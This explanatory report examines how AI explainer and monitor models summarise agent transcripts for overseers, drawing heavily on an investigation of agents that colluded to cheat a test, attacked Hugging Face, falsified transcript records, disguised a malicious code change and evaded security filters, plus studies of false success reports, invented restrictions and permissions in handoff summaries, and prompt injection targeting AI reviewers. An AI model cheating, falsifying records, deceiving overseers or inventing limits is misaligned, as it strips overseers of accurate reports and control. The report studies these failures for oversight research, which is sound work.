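# AI-written explanations of AI agents' actions, and how they can mislead human overseers

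## What is an explainer model, and where do human overseers depend on one?

An explainer is an AI model that reads the record of what another AI system did and describes it to a person, called the overseer. Companies and researchers use explainers because AI agents now act too fast, and leave records too long, for people to follow. The overseer relies on the description to decide whether to approve the agent's next step, stop the agent, correct its work or open an investigation.

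An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or other software. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes agents that browse the internet, write and run code, collaborate with other agents and speed up AI research. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) see agents as a break with older automation. Someone who switches on a navigation app delegates a fixed piece of work, while giving an agent a goal also means delegating discretion over how to reach it. An overseer therefore has to assess how the agent acted as well as the result.

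### From action to decision

A transcript is the stored record of one agent run. It contains the agent's actions, their results and any reasoning the agent wrote down. Reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts is called its chain of thought. It matters to overseers because it can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring the chain of thought for misbehaviour may be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

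Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix a program that fails one of its forty tests. The agent tries two fixes that don't work, then deletes the failing test and runs the other thirty-nine, which pass. The transcript records the delete command, the test output and a line of reasoning in which the agent calls the deleted test outdated. A second model, the explainer, reads the transcript and writes to the overseer that the agent removed an outdated test and confirmed that the suite passes. The overseer, who has eleven more runs to review, approves the change even though the program is still broken.

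Everything in that explanation is true except possibly the word "outdated". The agent gave that as its opinion in the transcript, but the overseer sees it stated as fact.

If the agent itself had ended the run by describing what it had done, that description would be a self-report. Passi and Singh call self-reports a poor and possibly harmful substitute for an audit, since they can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. An explainer is supposed to improve on self-reports by having a separate model read the record of the agent's actions and describe them to the overseer.

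A monitor has a narrower job, which is to score or flag an agent's conduct. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) describes the now common practice of using a language model as a monitor to review the agent's actions, its chain of thought or both. In the example, a monitor might only flag the deletion as suspicious. It becomes an explainer when it also tells a person what happened. One system can do both jobs, but the errors have different effects. If a monitor fails to flag a bad run, usually nobody reads that run, but if an explainer misdescribes it, the overseer comes away believing that somebody has checked it.

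### Why people delegate the reading

Even a trivial task can produce a long transcript. Passi and Singh cite a study of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, in which researchers asked which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to reach an answer, producing a log of 7,230 words. An overseer reading at an ordinary pace would need about half an hour to get through it.

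An overseer who checks only the answer, and not the log, can miss a flawed method. In a case from the computational biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did their fieldwork, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. Its figures fell within the permitted tolerance. The scientists discovered only when they went through the run that the agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that fly's speeds happened to be close to the average. The result was "numerically right but methodologically wrong", and nothing in the output revealed the error.

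Watching an agent live is no easier, because it revises its plan as it goes and the overseer has to keep up and still leave time to intervene. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) observed twelve employees of a large technology firm using a web agent. Many wanted to do something else while it ran, but when they came back they found the accumulated text repetitive and hard to get back into. Verifying the agent's work can take longer than doing the task by hand.

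The case for delegating the reading is strong, and even critics of current oversight concede part of it. Passi and Singh insist that builders must not hand auditing back to the agent, but they also want raw information compressed into cues that a person can use in time. When that information is free text from thousands of runs, in practice another language model has to compress it. But Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that a list of steps detailed enough to expose errors overwhelms the reader, while a summary of the general process can hide those errors.

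### Where overseers meet an explainer

*Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, divides oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in operation and investigating incidents afterwards. AI readers have a role in all three. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reports that AI companies, third-party organisations and governments use AI monitors. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) call such monitors the main form of oversight for agents inside the companies that develop them. Overseers depend on written explanations in four settings in particular.

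**While the agent works.** Magentic-UI, the Microsoft interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied, shows the user a plan, a description of each action, a summary of each group of actions, screenshots and a closing summary with the final answer. The working system writes this text, so it is closer to self-report than to a second opinion. Anthropic's Claude models come with a clearer example of an explainer. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, the visible "thinking" text is always a summary of the model's reasoning, written by a different model. The model that did the reasoning never receives the summary, so it cannot correct mistakes in it. No setting gives developers the raw chain of thought in readable form. They receive a full encrypted copy, which they pass back with their next request. Many recent Claude models return no thinking text unless the developer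 asks for the summary.

Some Claude models also write short progress updates between tool calls. In one of the guide's sample updates, the agent says it has "confirmed" that a piece of code never refreshes an expired token, and that it is now editing the file. An overseer who sees only the update learns that the agent checked this, but not how.

**When the agent asks for permission.** Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can pause before running a command and show it to the user for approval. In its auto mode, a classifier reviews the actions instead of the user. Many users don't understand raw shell commands, and some tools have added explanations. A change note for *codex cli*, a coding agent that runs in the terminal, introduces an "Explain this command" option at the approval prompt. The software sends the command to a language model, and the user reads the answer before deciding. In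 a forum post, *Add “Explain” to shell command approval (Run once / Allow / Skip)*, a user of the coding tool Cursor asked for the same feature, so as to stop approving "opaque one-liners". The user wanted it to explain each part of the command and the intent behind it. A model can work out what each part does from the command alone, but to explain the intent it has to rely on the agent's stated purpose, which is what a cautious user would most want to verify.

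Human overseers may depend on an explainer model when they must review many runs at once. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes how the company monitored its own employees' use of Claude Code. For more than 90% of staff, a supervisor model checked at least 10% of code edits and terminal commands, each time taking into account the earlier actions in the run. It raised about 10,000 flags a week. A second model removed common kinds of false alarm, and a tool built on that same model summarized the remaining flags in layers. One researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week, or one transcript for every 500 original flags.

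The supervisor here is a monitor, and the summarising tool is an explainer. The supervisor caught between 91% and 100% of the attacks in three staged sets, and it caught all five real runs that staff had altered by hand to include an attack. Anthropic did not evaluate the filter, and it lists no test of the summaries. Yet the researcher sees only the summaries for all but those twenty or so transcripts.

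**After an incident.** In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological-weapons content had not been working on a system that contractors used to chat with its models. The company then ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every human message from the affected period, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. Anyone reassured about the millions of conversations it did not mark is relying on the model's reading of them. Overseers depend on AI in the same way when the transcripts come from agents rather than chats, as they did when METR and Redwood Research used AI analysts to investigate the July 2026 break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

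### Where the chain can break

An explanation can be no better than the record it is based on. In the contractor case, the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging of flagged traffic, so the ordinary review process had no logs of that traffic to examine, and Anthropic had to go back to the raw conversations. Records can also be incomplete by design. A company that builds its own explainer on top of Claude can give it only another model's summary of the agent's chain of thought.

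The account can be mistaken even when the record is complete. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed a participant who was using Magentic-UI to order a pizza and added garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held two. Omissions are harder to spot than false statements. When AISI used an AI monitor to search test runs for cheating, its staff revised the monitor several times and checked it against cases they had identified by hand. They still present their counts as a lower bound because the monitor may have missed some cheating.

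Errors can also lean in one direction. An account has a favourable slant when it describes conduct as more innocent or more successful than the record shows. For example, an explainer might write "removed an outdated test" when the agent deleted the only failing test after two failed repairs. An overseer who read the second description would probably look further. The most extreme case is a clean report, which mentions nothing of concern. Most clean reports are presumably correct, since most runs are sound, but an overseer can't tell from the report alone whether it is one of the wrong ones.

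An explainer can lead an overseer to approve a harmful change without any intent to deceive. The explainer in the example had no stake in the agent's success. It repeated the word "outdated" from the transcript and had no evidence against it. A deliberately deceptive model would be a more serious problem, since it could concentrate its errors in the runs that mattered most.

An explainer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the agent. If the agent misclassifies a harmful command as harmless, an explainer with similar training may do the same, and its agreement then adds little. Common arrangements make such shared blind spots more likely. The explain option in *codex cli* uses the same model as the agent. According to monika_j and Hobbhahn, developers often build monitors from their own internal models. They report that in February, the supervisor at Anthropic was Claude Opus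 4.5, while the model used most internally was its successor, Opus 4.6.

Outsiders can also interfere through prompt injection, which is text placed in material a model reads that the model treats as an instruction. For example, an agent might open a web page containing a hidden instruction for any AI reviewer to describe the visit as routine. The page's text goes into the transcript, which the explainer has to read. The agent could also write such an instruction itself.

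Finally, the overseer may reject a good account or accept a bad one. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system reports and to search less hard for evidence against it. Passi and Singh argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people grow complacent. But an overseer who distrusts every account must go back to reading everything. Researchers use the term "appropriate reliance" for accepting an account when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

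User studies suggest that this is difficult, and Anthropic's experience with approval prompts in Claude Code supports this. Most users let code changes and simple commands through automatically. When people did review commands, Anthropic judged their review a weak defense against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the user's request. Its explanation is that reviewers stop being careful because nearly all the commands they see are harmless.

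## What went wrong when investigators relied on AI analysts in the Hugging Face incident?

The fullest public record of people relying on AI explainers comes from the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstruct how agents run by OpenAI came to attack the platform in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, and explain in unusual detail how much of that reconstruction they had to take from other AI agents. Wijk and Cotra work at METR. Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety research nonprofit, and took part as a contractor to METR.

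In early July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must use one specified flaw to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Perhaps 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to leave one another messages on a shared software server and used it to work out how to cheat. Within hours they could compute the correct flag for any task. They believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag illegitimately. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, but the agents spent days looking for ways to fool the supposed scorer. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked.

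### How three people covered 1,300 transcripts

OpenAI invited the investigators for two days and then asked them back twice, for a total of six days on its premises. They started with about 80 transcripts and ended with about 1,300, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, equates the transcripts alone to roughly 10,000 novels. Assuming 90,000 words per novel and a reading speed of 240 words a minute, one person would need about 48 hours to read an average transcript. Three people reading ten hours a day for six days would have finished fewer than four. Even that is probably too high, because Albergotti's figure works out to less than a million tokens (the word fragments that models process) per transcript, and many ran to several million.

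The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model. Sol was the explainer, and the three investigators were the overseers. They used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI, which also raised their usage limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute.

Sol's work passed through several layers before a person saw it. In what the investigators called a "sweep", copies of Sol read every transcript in pieces, looking for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive humans. For each piece, they listed the most relevant entries, explained what was happening and rated each entry's importance from 1 to 5. An analysis agent, also running on Sol, then read the top-rated entries and a random selection of others. Sometimes it sent a sub-agent to read a whole transcript and answer questions about it. It then wrote up its conclusions and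 the most noteworthy anecdotes. The investigators ran twelve sweeps over the full set of transcripts and many smaller analyses, often with one analysis agent managing a large tree of sub-agents.

The AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than three people could absorb. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to read much of the output from the sweeps on joint projects and team structures. They did read many of the agents' messages themselves, along with parts of many transcripts. An AI analyst had usually picked those parts, though some were chosen at random and OpenAI's researchers suggested others.

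### Errors that nobody caught at first

Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, semi-jokingly calls the effort a "slop-vestigation" in a post on X. He writes that the AI analysts' output often lacked key details or was wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. One analyst left a large amount of data out of an early draft figure, and the investigators did not realise this for some time. Another invented several differences between two sets of transcripts. A third, given the open-ended job of finding interesting phenomena, made many claims that did not hold up under scrutiny, though it did find some real conflicts between agents.

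In one case, a later search showed how much an earlier one had missed. To find out how complete their early data were, the investigators had an analysis agent trace a sample of board messages back to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the analysis agent traced three of them. OpenAI later searched the same set of about 285 transcripts more thoroughly and traced six. The sample is tiny, but the first search missed at least half of the messages that could be traced. On their last visit, the investigators told the analysis agent to search exhaustively and to try other methods if it failed. It traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them, though by then it also had a nearly complete set of transcripts to search.

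A more serious omission was that an early sweep for deception did not reveal that agents had falsified tool-call records in their transcripts. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain such records, which differ from what the agents' computers actually did. Cotra (2026) writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that on its second-to-last day, the team discovered the agents' efforts to manipulate their records. The investigators then ran a sweep for tampering and found the 96 cases by following up on its results. Even this sweep missed some falsifications, including one by the agent that had founded the message board. Wijk and colleagues think that Sol had trouble following activity in background processes. If the investigators had stopped after the second visit, they would have published without knowing that some of their evidence was false.

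All the falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to recognise. Cotra explains in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra* that the agents had not altered their written reasoning. A reader could see an agent state that it was about to falsify a record, followed by a record that made no sense. Wijk and colleagues can't rule out subtler cases, which would by design be harder to find. They consider such cases unlikely because they would expect to have seen some attempts that were better than the crude tests but short of a perfect forgery.

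Some of the percentages also depended on how Sol interpreted its instructions. Wijk and colleagues write that at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria and included some other kinds of tampering. The investigators suspect that the classifier behind the lower figure interpreted its instructions too narrowly. A reader who saw only one of these figures would not know that the other was possible.

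### Analysts that took the agents' side

Wijk and colleagues also found that Sol would often "uncritically adopt the perspective" of the agent whose transcript it was reading. This biases conclusions in a consistent direction, whereas missing data can bias them in any direction. Their main example is an agent that used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository. The agent titled the proposal "Draft: CI diagnostics" and described it as a temporary network check, which a busy engineer might approve as routine maintenance.

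The analysis agent that wrote up this episode did not clearly say that the conduct was malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues call its analysis "substantially misleading", although they found no outright lie in it. Its omissions made the conduct look better than it was.

The investigators then had another analysis agent review the same behaviour. It concluded that the original write-up may have overstated the concern, because the agent under review had approval from the board and, as far as it knew, may have had the repository owner's approval too. But "the board" was the message board, where the approval came from other agents taking part in the same attack. Albergotti compares this to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because the other robbers had approved the job. The argument about the owner is also weak, because an agent that uses stolen credentials and disguises its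 actions has given little sign that it thinks it has permission.

The second opinion made the account worse, though people often ask for one as a safeguard. An overseer who had only the two texts would have seen one analyst express mild concern and another call that concern excessive, and might reasonably have settled somewhere in between. But the deception was more serious than either analyst suggested, and the disguised proposal was among the strongest examples the investigators found when they searched for agents trying to deceive people. The investigators have no specific evidence that either analyst understated the deception on purpose.

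In a smaller case that is harder to judge, an agent had reasoned that it could load its code in a different way that would be "less suspicious". An analysis agent played this down, reasoning that the agent was worried about an automated filter and not a person. That may well be right, and the distinction mattered because the sweep was looking for attempts to deceive humans. But hiding malicious code from a security filter is still misconduct, and an overseer who read only that the case was not very concerning could easily have missed the misconduct.

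Wijk and colleagues also suspect Sol of the opposite distortion, exaggerating how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. Both distortions can occur together, because an analyst that trusts the agents' own accounts will repeat their boasts as well as their excuses. The agents described their work using terms such as teams, owners, deadlines and vetoes. Sometimes they followed these rules sensibly, but one agent announced a risky plan, allowed about forty seconds for objections and went ahead when none arrived. An analyst that used the agents' vocabulary could truthfully report that they had a veto procedure and still mislead readers about how much of a check it provided.

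The sweeps suggested that the agents often reasoned about evading automated security checks but only rarely about deceiving humans. Sol's leniency matters most for this reassuring finding, because the investigators relied on Sol to identify deception, and in the stolen-credentials case it failed to label the deception as such. OpenAI's researchers had formed the same impression as the investigators, and OpenAI's own search for severe deception, still under way at the time, had found nothing notable. Wijk and colleagues nevertheless warn that their scans could have missed much clearer examples, especially if there were only a few.

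### Why spot checks were hard

Having a person check some of the AI analysts' claims against the transcripts worked less well than one might expect. The investigators tried to do this for their most important claims, and told the analysts to present their arguments with evidence so that a human could follow them.

Much of the evidence was hard to understand by itself. The agents wrote their messages as directory names, which have a length limit, and packed them with abbreviations and private references. The message that opened the board asked for ideas because a bug had "NO_CONSUMER". This meant that the agent's assigned flaw produced output that no other part of the program used, so the task was impossible. For most of the investigation, the investigators thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. On the third visit, they learned that it was the name of an agent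 that had directed much of the cheating. Someone who checks a quotation against the transcript can confirm that the words are there and still misunderstand them.

The AI analysts' reports were long and often hard to follow, and they often failed to highlight the most important findings. No analyst had an overview to pass on. Greenblatt points out that a single analysis agent could read only a tiny fraction of the transcripts, and that such agents may have trouble using sub-agents effectively. He adds that the agents seemed to struggle to understand the events, yet often explained them overconfidently.

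Spot checks are also much better at testing what an explainer includes than what it leaves out. If an analyst presents five excerpts, a person can look up all five, but to test a claim that agents hardly ever did something, they have to read the material the analyst passed over. Sloan makes a related point in *Digital pantograph*, complaining that a language model that reads documents to answer questions will return answers to those questions, whereas people who read the documents themselves also come away with new questions. The falsified records are a fairly good example. A general search for deception missed them, and the investigators found most of the cases only once they knew what to ask for.

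The investigators also had limited access to the evidence. They could consult the transcripts only on OpenAI's premises but did much of their writing elsewhere, and they concede in several footnotes that they could not settle a detail because they had already left. In one such case, an agent had promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its own task, and then tried to put it off. Its reasoning ended with a decision to keep the promise, but the AI analyst's write-up did not make clear whether the analyst had confirmed that the experiment took place. Wijk and colleagues write that the agent "appears to decide" to go through with it, and explain the doubt in a footnote. Cotra leaves out that doubt when retelling the story on the Dwarkesh Podcast, and says that the agent decided to do it. The slip is small, but it shows how easily an explainer's uncertainty gets lost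 as a story is retold. Readers of the published version have even less access to the evidence, since OpenAI allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning.

The checks that worked compared results against a reliable record. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators used Sol to help build a method for estimating them. OpenAI then looked up the true times of 20 actions. Times taken directly from the transcripts were correct to within seconds, and those estimated in between were off by a few minutes at most. Message tracing could be checked in a similar way, because the action that wrote a message is either in a transcript or it isn't. The agents' motives could not be checked this way. Wijk and colleagues published a table of why 100 agents joined the attack, which lists 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it. They did not have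 time to inspect those classifications in detail. The broad result is plausible because it matches much of what the agents wrote on the board, but the exact figures rest on Sol's judgement.

### An implicated model as the investigator

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI has since locked away. The rest were copies of Sol, which also accounts for 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in the largest set OpenAI provided. The investigators were therefore asking a model to report on an attack that other copies of it had taken part in.

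Critics objected that this method would fail when people most needed it. If the models really were colluding, an implicated model could shield the others, and its overseers would receive a less alarming account with no sign that anything was missing. Wijk and colleagues had already conceded most of this, writing that their method was "not robust" to analysts that set out to deceive them. They noticed no case of Sol lying, but are not confident that they would have. They also say that reading transcripts full of cooperating agents may have made Sol more inclined to cooperate with those agents.

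Sol's record gave some grounds for concern. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that METR estimated the length of software task the model can complete at either 11 hours or 270, depending on how one counts the tasks on which it cheated. METR found it reassuring that the cheating was so obvious, since this suggested that more serious problems would also be noticed. That reasoning applies less well to explanations, because a lenient description of another agent's behaviour looks much like a fair one unless somebody goes back to the transcript, whereas a tester can find out whether a program works.

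Wijk and colleagues write that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had, and the volume of text supports this claim. But they believe a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the AI analysts' errors and produced much more useful write-ups. Better prompts helped the AI analysts somewhat.

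This is a good argument for using AI, but not for using Sol in particular. The only other analysis model that Wijk and colleagues name, GPT-5.6 Terra, is also from OpenAI; they used it to sort messages by topic. They do not say whether OpenAI would have let them use another developer's model. OpenAI might have refused because it treated much of the agents' reasoning as confidential and may not have wanted to send it to a competitor's servers. Safety filters could also have been an obstacle. Sol's filters interfered with the work until OpenAI provided a version without the cybersecurity filters, and an outside company might not have made that exception. An openly available model running on OpenAI's own computers would have avoided both problems, though it would probably have been less capable.

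Using another developer's model instead of Sol would have lowered the risk of collusion. But that model would have had the same cryptic messages and incomplete records to work from, and it might have been just as lenient, since models from different developers can make the same mistakes. Using both models would have been a surer improvement, because the investigators could have started with the transcripts where the two disagreed about an agent's conduct, before reading the hundreds of others.

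Greenblatt saw no strong reason to think the analysts would sabotage the work. He believes the team got the overall story right, along with a fairly good picture of how the agents reasoned about helping one another and about breaking the rules. But he thinks future investigators will probably lack several of this team's advantages, including analysts that seemed to act in good faith and agents that reasoned in ordinary language and were mostly not much more capable than people. In his view, the difficulty of understanding such incidents is growing faster than the help that better models provide.

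## How does an account of an agent's actions lose or distort what happened?

Many of the AI analysts' errors in the Hugging Face investigation can be explained without bias or bad faith. Facts can drop out or change when software records a run, when an explainer describes it, and when another model condenses many descriptions. A later stage can't restore those facts without going back to the original.

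### Records that the agent wrote itself

The software around an agent logs its commands and their output, but the agent writes the reasoning, notes and closing report. The agent's writing is usually the easiest part of a transcript to read, and an explainer that only repeats it is presenting the agent's self-report as if it were the explainer's own account.

An agent's closing report can be badly wrong. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) gave small, openly available models tasks such as reading a file or downloading a document, and made many of them impossible to complete as instructed. For example, a file would not open, or the only available source was a decoy. The researchers counted a report as faithful if the agent admitted the problem or disclosed that it had used another source, and as false if the agent guessed an answer or quietly used a substitute and then reported success.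 They did not try to determine whether the agent meant to deceive.

When told not to give up, Gemma3-12B-it made false reports in 58% of runs and Qwen3-8B in 81%. The rates were similar under neutral instructions (58% and 74%) but fell to 38% and 33% when the models were told to report failures and limitations. Xu and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the agents' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Whenever the classifier estimated a high risk of a false report, the agent received a prompt to check its claims against what it had done. This cut false reports from 57% of runs to 16%, averaged over both models and all three instructions.

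Tests of small models on tasks built to provoke failure don't show how often deployed agents misreport their actions, but more capable models also misreport theirs. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked.

All of these are self-reports, so the rates don't measure how often explainers make errors. An explainer can see that the file never opened if it has the full transcript, but not if it receives only the closing report.

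Agents also write summaries for their own use. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on long jobs, tools such as Claude Code and Codex have the agent summarise its progress, discard most of the earlier history and continue from the summary. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) examined the statements about permissions in these summaries. Chu used artificial record-keeping, reporting and coding tasks, each with a ledger of what the agent could do freely, what needed approval and what was forbidden. Chu could then check the summaries against the ledger.

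On tasks held back for testing, 1.2% of the summaries by Qwen3-8B and 2.4% of those by gpt-oss-20b included a restriction that did not exist. False permissions appeared in 0.1% of Qwen3-8B's summaries and 1.3% of gpt-oss-20b's. The true rates are probably higher, because two AI readers checked only the summaries that a crude filter had picked out, and the two people who checked a sample judged more of the statements false than the AI readers did.

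False permissions in summaries are rare but can do damage. In one run, a fictional colleague called Ben Mehta approved a rename at the first step and withdrew his approval at the third. The agent's summary still listed the approval, conditional on a maintenance window being open. The next instance of the agent starts with only its standing instructions and the summary. In one group of folder-renaming runs, that next instance went ahead without permission in 8 of 12 runs, but in only 1 of 12 when Chu had replaced the false sentences with neutral filler.

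After seeing the results, Chu pooled two sets of these replays. Replacing the false permissions cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and agents that kept their full history took none. In a later set, the drop was smaller, from 17 to 11 in 48 runs. Removing invented restrictions had no clear effect in Chu's planned test, and a follow-up showed only a fragile effect.

Many of the invented restrictions seem to have started as guesses. Chu traced 64 of them and found that in 46 cases the agent had reasoned earlier that the action might need approval, and the handoff summary then presented this guess as a requirement. The agents' instructions included the vague sentence "Some actions need approval", which may have encouraged this. When Chu replaced it with a sentence explaining where approval requirements come from, the share of summaries with an invented restriction fell from 1.8%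 to 0.3% on the test tasks.

An explainer that reads Mehta's case from the handoff onwards will find a note of the approval, then the rename, and will reasonably describe the change as approved. The withdrawal of that approval appears only in the discarded history. Even if the company has stored that history, the explainer must connect two distant passages to notice the conflict.

Chu's models are small, but OpenAI has found worse problems in its own training runs. According to figures Chu cites, OpenAI flagged instructions to hide failures and make up missing data in 2.15% of one model's handoff summaries and 0.27% of another's. OpenAI reports that better grading during training lowered the rate.

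Agents' chains of thought are also becoming less revealing. In AISI's pre-release tests of models, Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), describes models that solve harder problems than before without writing out their steps. The models are also better at leaving content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models do this without being told.

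OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent, although the prediction relies on proxies the researchers call imperfect. The model card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, quoted by The Stack, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misconduct that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. But when an agent writes down less of its reasoning, an explainer that can list every action may still have to guess their purpose.

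### Errors in reading a complete record

Suppose a company asks an agent to back up and then delete all customer accounts that nobody has used for two years. The transcript has five entries:

1. The agent searches the database and finds 412 inactive accounts.
2. It starts a backup. The backup tool returns "Backup closed. 260 of 412 records written. Disk full."
3. It deletes all 412 accounts in batches of 50.
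4. It searches again and finds no inactive accounts.
5. It reports that the clean-up is complete.

The company has lost 152 customer records for which it has no copy. Here are three summaries that an explainer might write.

| Summary | Failure |
|---|---|
| The agent backed up 412 inactive accounts, tested the backup and deleted the accounts. | Misreading and invention |
| The agent found 412 inactive accounts and deleted them. A final search found none left. | Omission |
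| The agent deleted 412 inactive accounts in batches of 50, which limits the load on the database, and confirmed that none remained. The backup closed with 260 records written. | Wrong emphasis |

The summary that mentions a tested backup contains two mistakes. Its writer misread "closed" in the transcript as "completed". The writer also invented the backup test, as no entry resembles one. A model might add a test because careful engineers usually test their backups. Anyone who looks at the second entry can see either mistake.

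Every claim in the shortest summary is true, so the overseer has to notice that it doesn't mention a backup. That is easy for the person who asked for one, but much harder for someone reviewing forty runs that other people started, who may not know the task included a backup.

The longest summary includes the failed backup, so it would pass a test that checked only for that. But the failure comes last, after an unnecessary detail about batches, and the reader has to subtract 260 from 412 and realise that the missing records can't be recovered. A good summary would open with the permanent loss of 152 records. To write it, the explainer needs to have the company's reason for wanting a backup as well as the tool's output.

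METR's AI analysts made all of these errors, but on transcripts much longer than five entries, and length adds a difficulty of its own. Xu and colleagues asked two outside models, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, to detect false completion reports from the final answer alone, from the answer and the last 30% of the transcript, or from the answer and the full transcript. They scored the results by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when a detector catches more of the real cases and raises fewer false alarms.

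Both models scored lower with the whole transcript than with the last 30% for each of the three agents they judged, though most of the gaps were tiny. The largest gap was when GPT-4o-mini judged Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.62 with the whole transcript, 0.66 with the last 30%, and 0.70 with only the final answer. Xu and colleagues suspect that tool errors, drafts and irrelevant reasoning distracted the judges.

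Newer models may cope better with long records, and an explainer should not read only the end. In a longer version of the database run, the failed backup might well fall in the first 70% of the transcript, and an explainer that read only the last 30% would miss it. Shortening the record makes misreading less likely, but it always leaves something out.

### An experiment with invented languages

Summaries still have to leave things out, so it matters how much a good one can convey. In 2026 a group of researchers tested this using invented languages, for which every answer was known. The case they had in mind was an overseer who must decide whether to release a new agent based on 10,000 pieces of AI-produced safety research, but a summary of that research would be hard to score.

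The experiment used 48 invented languages, with grammar rules drawn from a catalogue of real ones. Each language had a few broad rules, such as the order of subject, object and verb, along with some rarer exceptions. A strong model, the summariser, received a glossary and 100 short phrases with their English translations, worked out the grammar and summarised it within a length limit. A weaker model, the reader, then received the glossary and the summary but not the example phrases. It had to translate 40 new phrases or, in another version, judge whether a proposed translation was correct. The reader's score measured how useful the summary was.

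The summarisers were three Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. The reader, Gemma-3-12B, translated 43% of the phrases correctly with Opus's best summary, which was only 150 tokens long, and 40% with all 100 examples and no summary, a difference within the margin of error. With both, it translated 50% correctly, and it did better than with the examples alone in 39 of the 48 languages.

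The summary also helped more than the complete and correct list of grammar rules. It still helped more when the researchers cut that list down to the rules Opus had included, so the advantage came from clearer wording rather than from leaving out confusing exceptions. An explanation can evidently make evidence easier to use as well as shorter.

But skill at the task did not guarantee a good summary. When the strong models translated the phrases themselves, Sonnet got 93% right and Opus 99%. Yet Sonnet's best summary helped Gemma only about as much as 15 examples did, while Opus's helped as much as all 100. Haiku's helped less than ten examples did.

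In one language the verb comes last, after the object and the subject, but Sonnet's summary put it in the middle. Sonnet also mistook a prefix that marks animals for a singular marker, although the examples included a word with both the prefix and the plural ending. Presumably Sonnet could often translate a phrase by matching it to similar examples, without having a correct rule to pass on. Similarly, a monitor could detect misconduct reliably without being able to explain it well, so its detection score is no evidence that its explanations would be good.

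Longer summaries helped Gemma translate up to a point. Its accuracy peaked with 150-token summaries from Opus and 200-token summaries from the other models, then fell by four to eight percentage points as the summaries grew wordier without adding rules. When Gemma only had to judge translations, its accuracy rose with summary length to 77% (guessing would give 50%) and levelled off at around 300 tokens. This second result is more relevant to overseers, who mostly judge work rather than redo it.

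A model that couldn't translate well could still use a summary to check translations, though not very accurately. The summaries didn't improve the translations of Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model, but with one of them it judged 64% of translations correctly, compared with 51% with the glossary alone.

When the limit fell below 150 tokens, every summariser had to drop some rules. Opus chose better than the others which ones to keep. The weaker models were also less likely to have worked out the rare exceptions. When Opus was told that the reader held a false belief about the grammar, it adjusted the summary to correct that belief in 44 of the 48 languages. But when it was told that the reader already knew a rule, it left the rule out in only two languages and wasted space in the rest.

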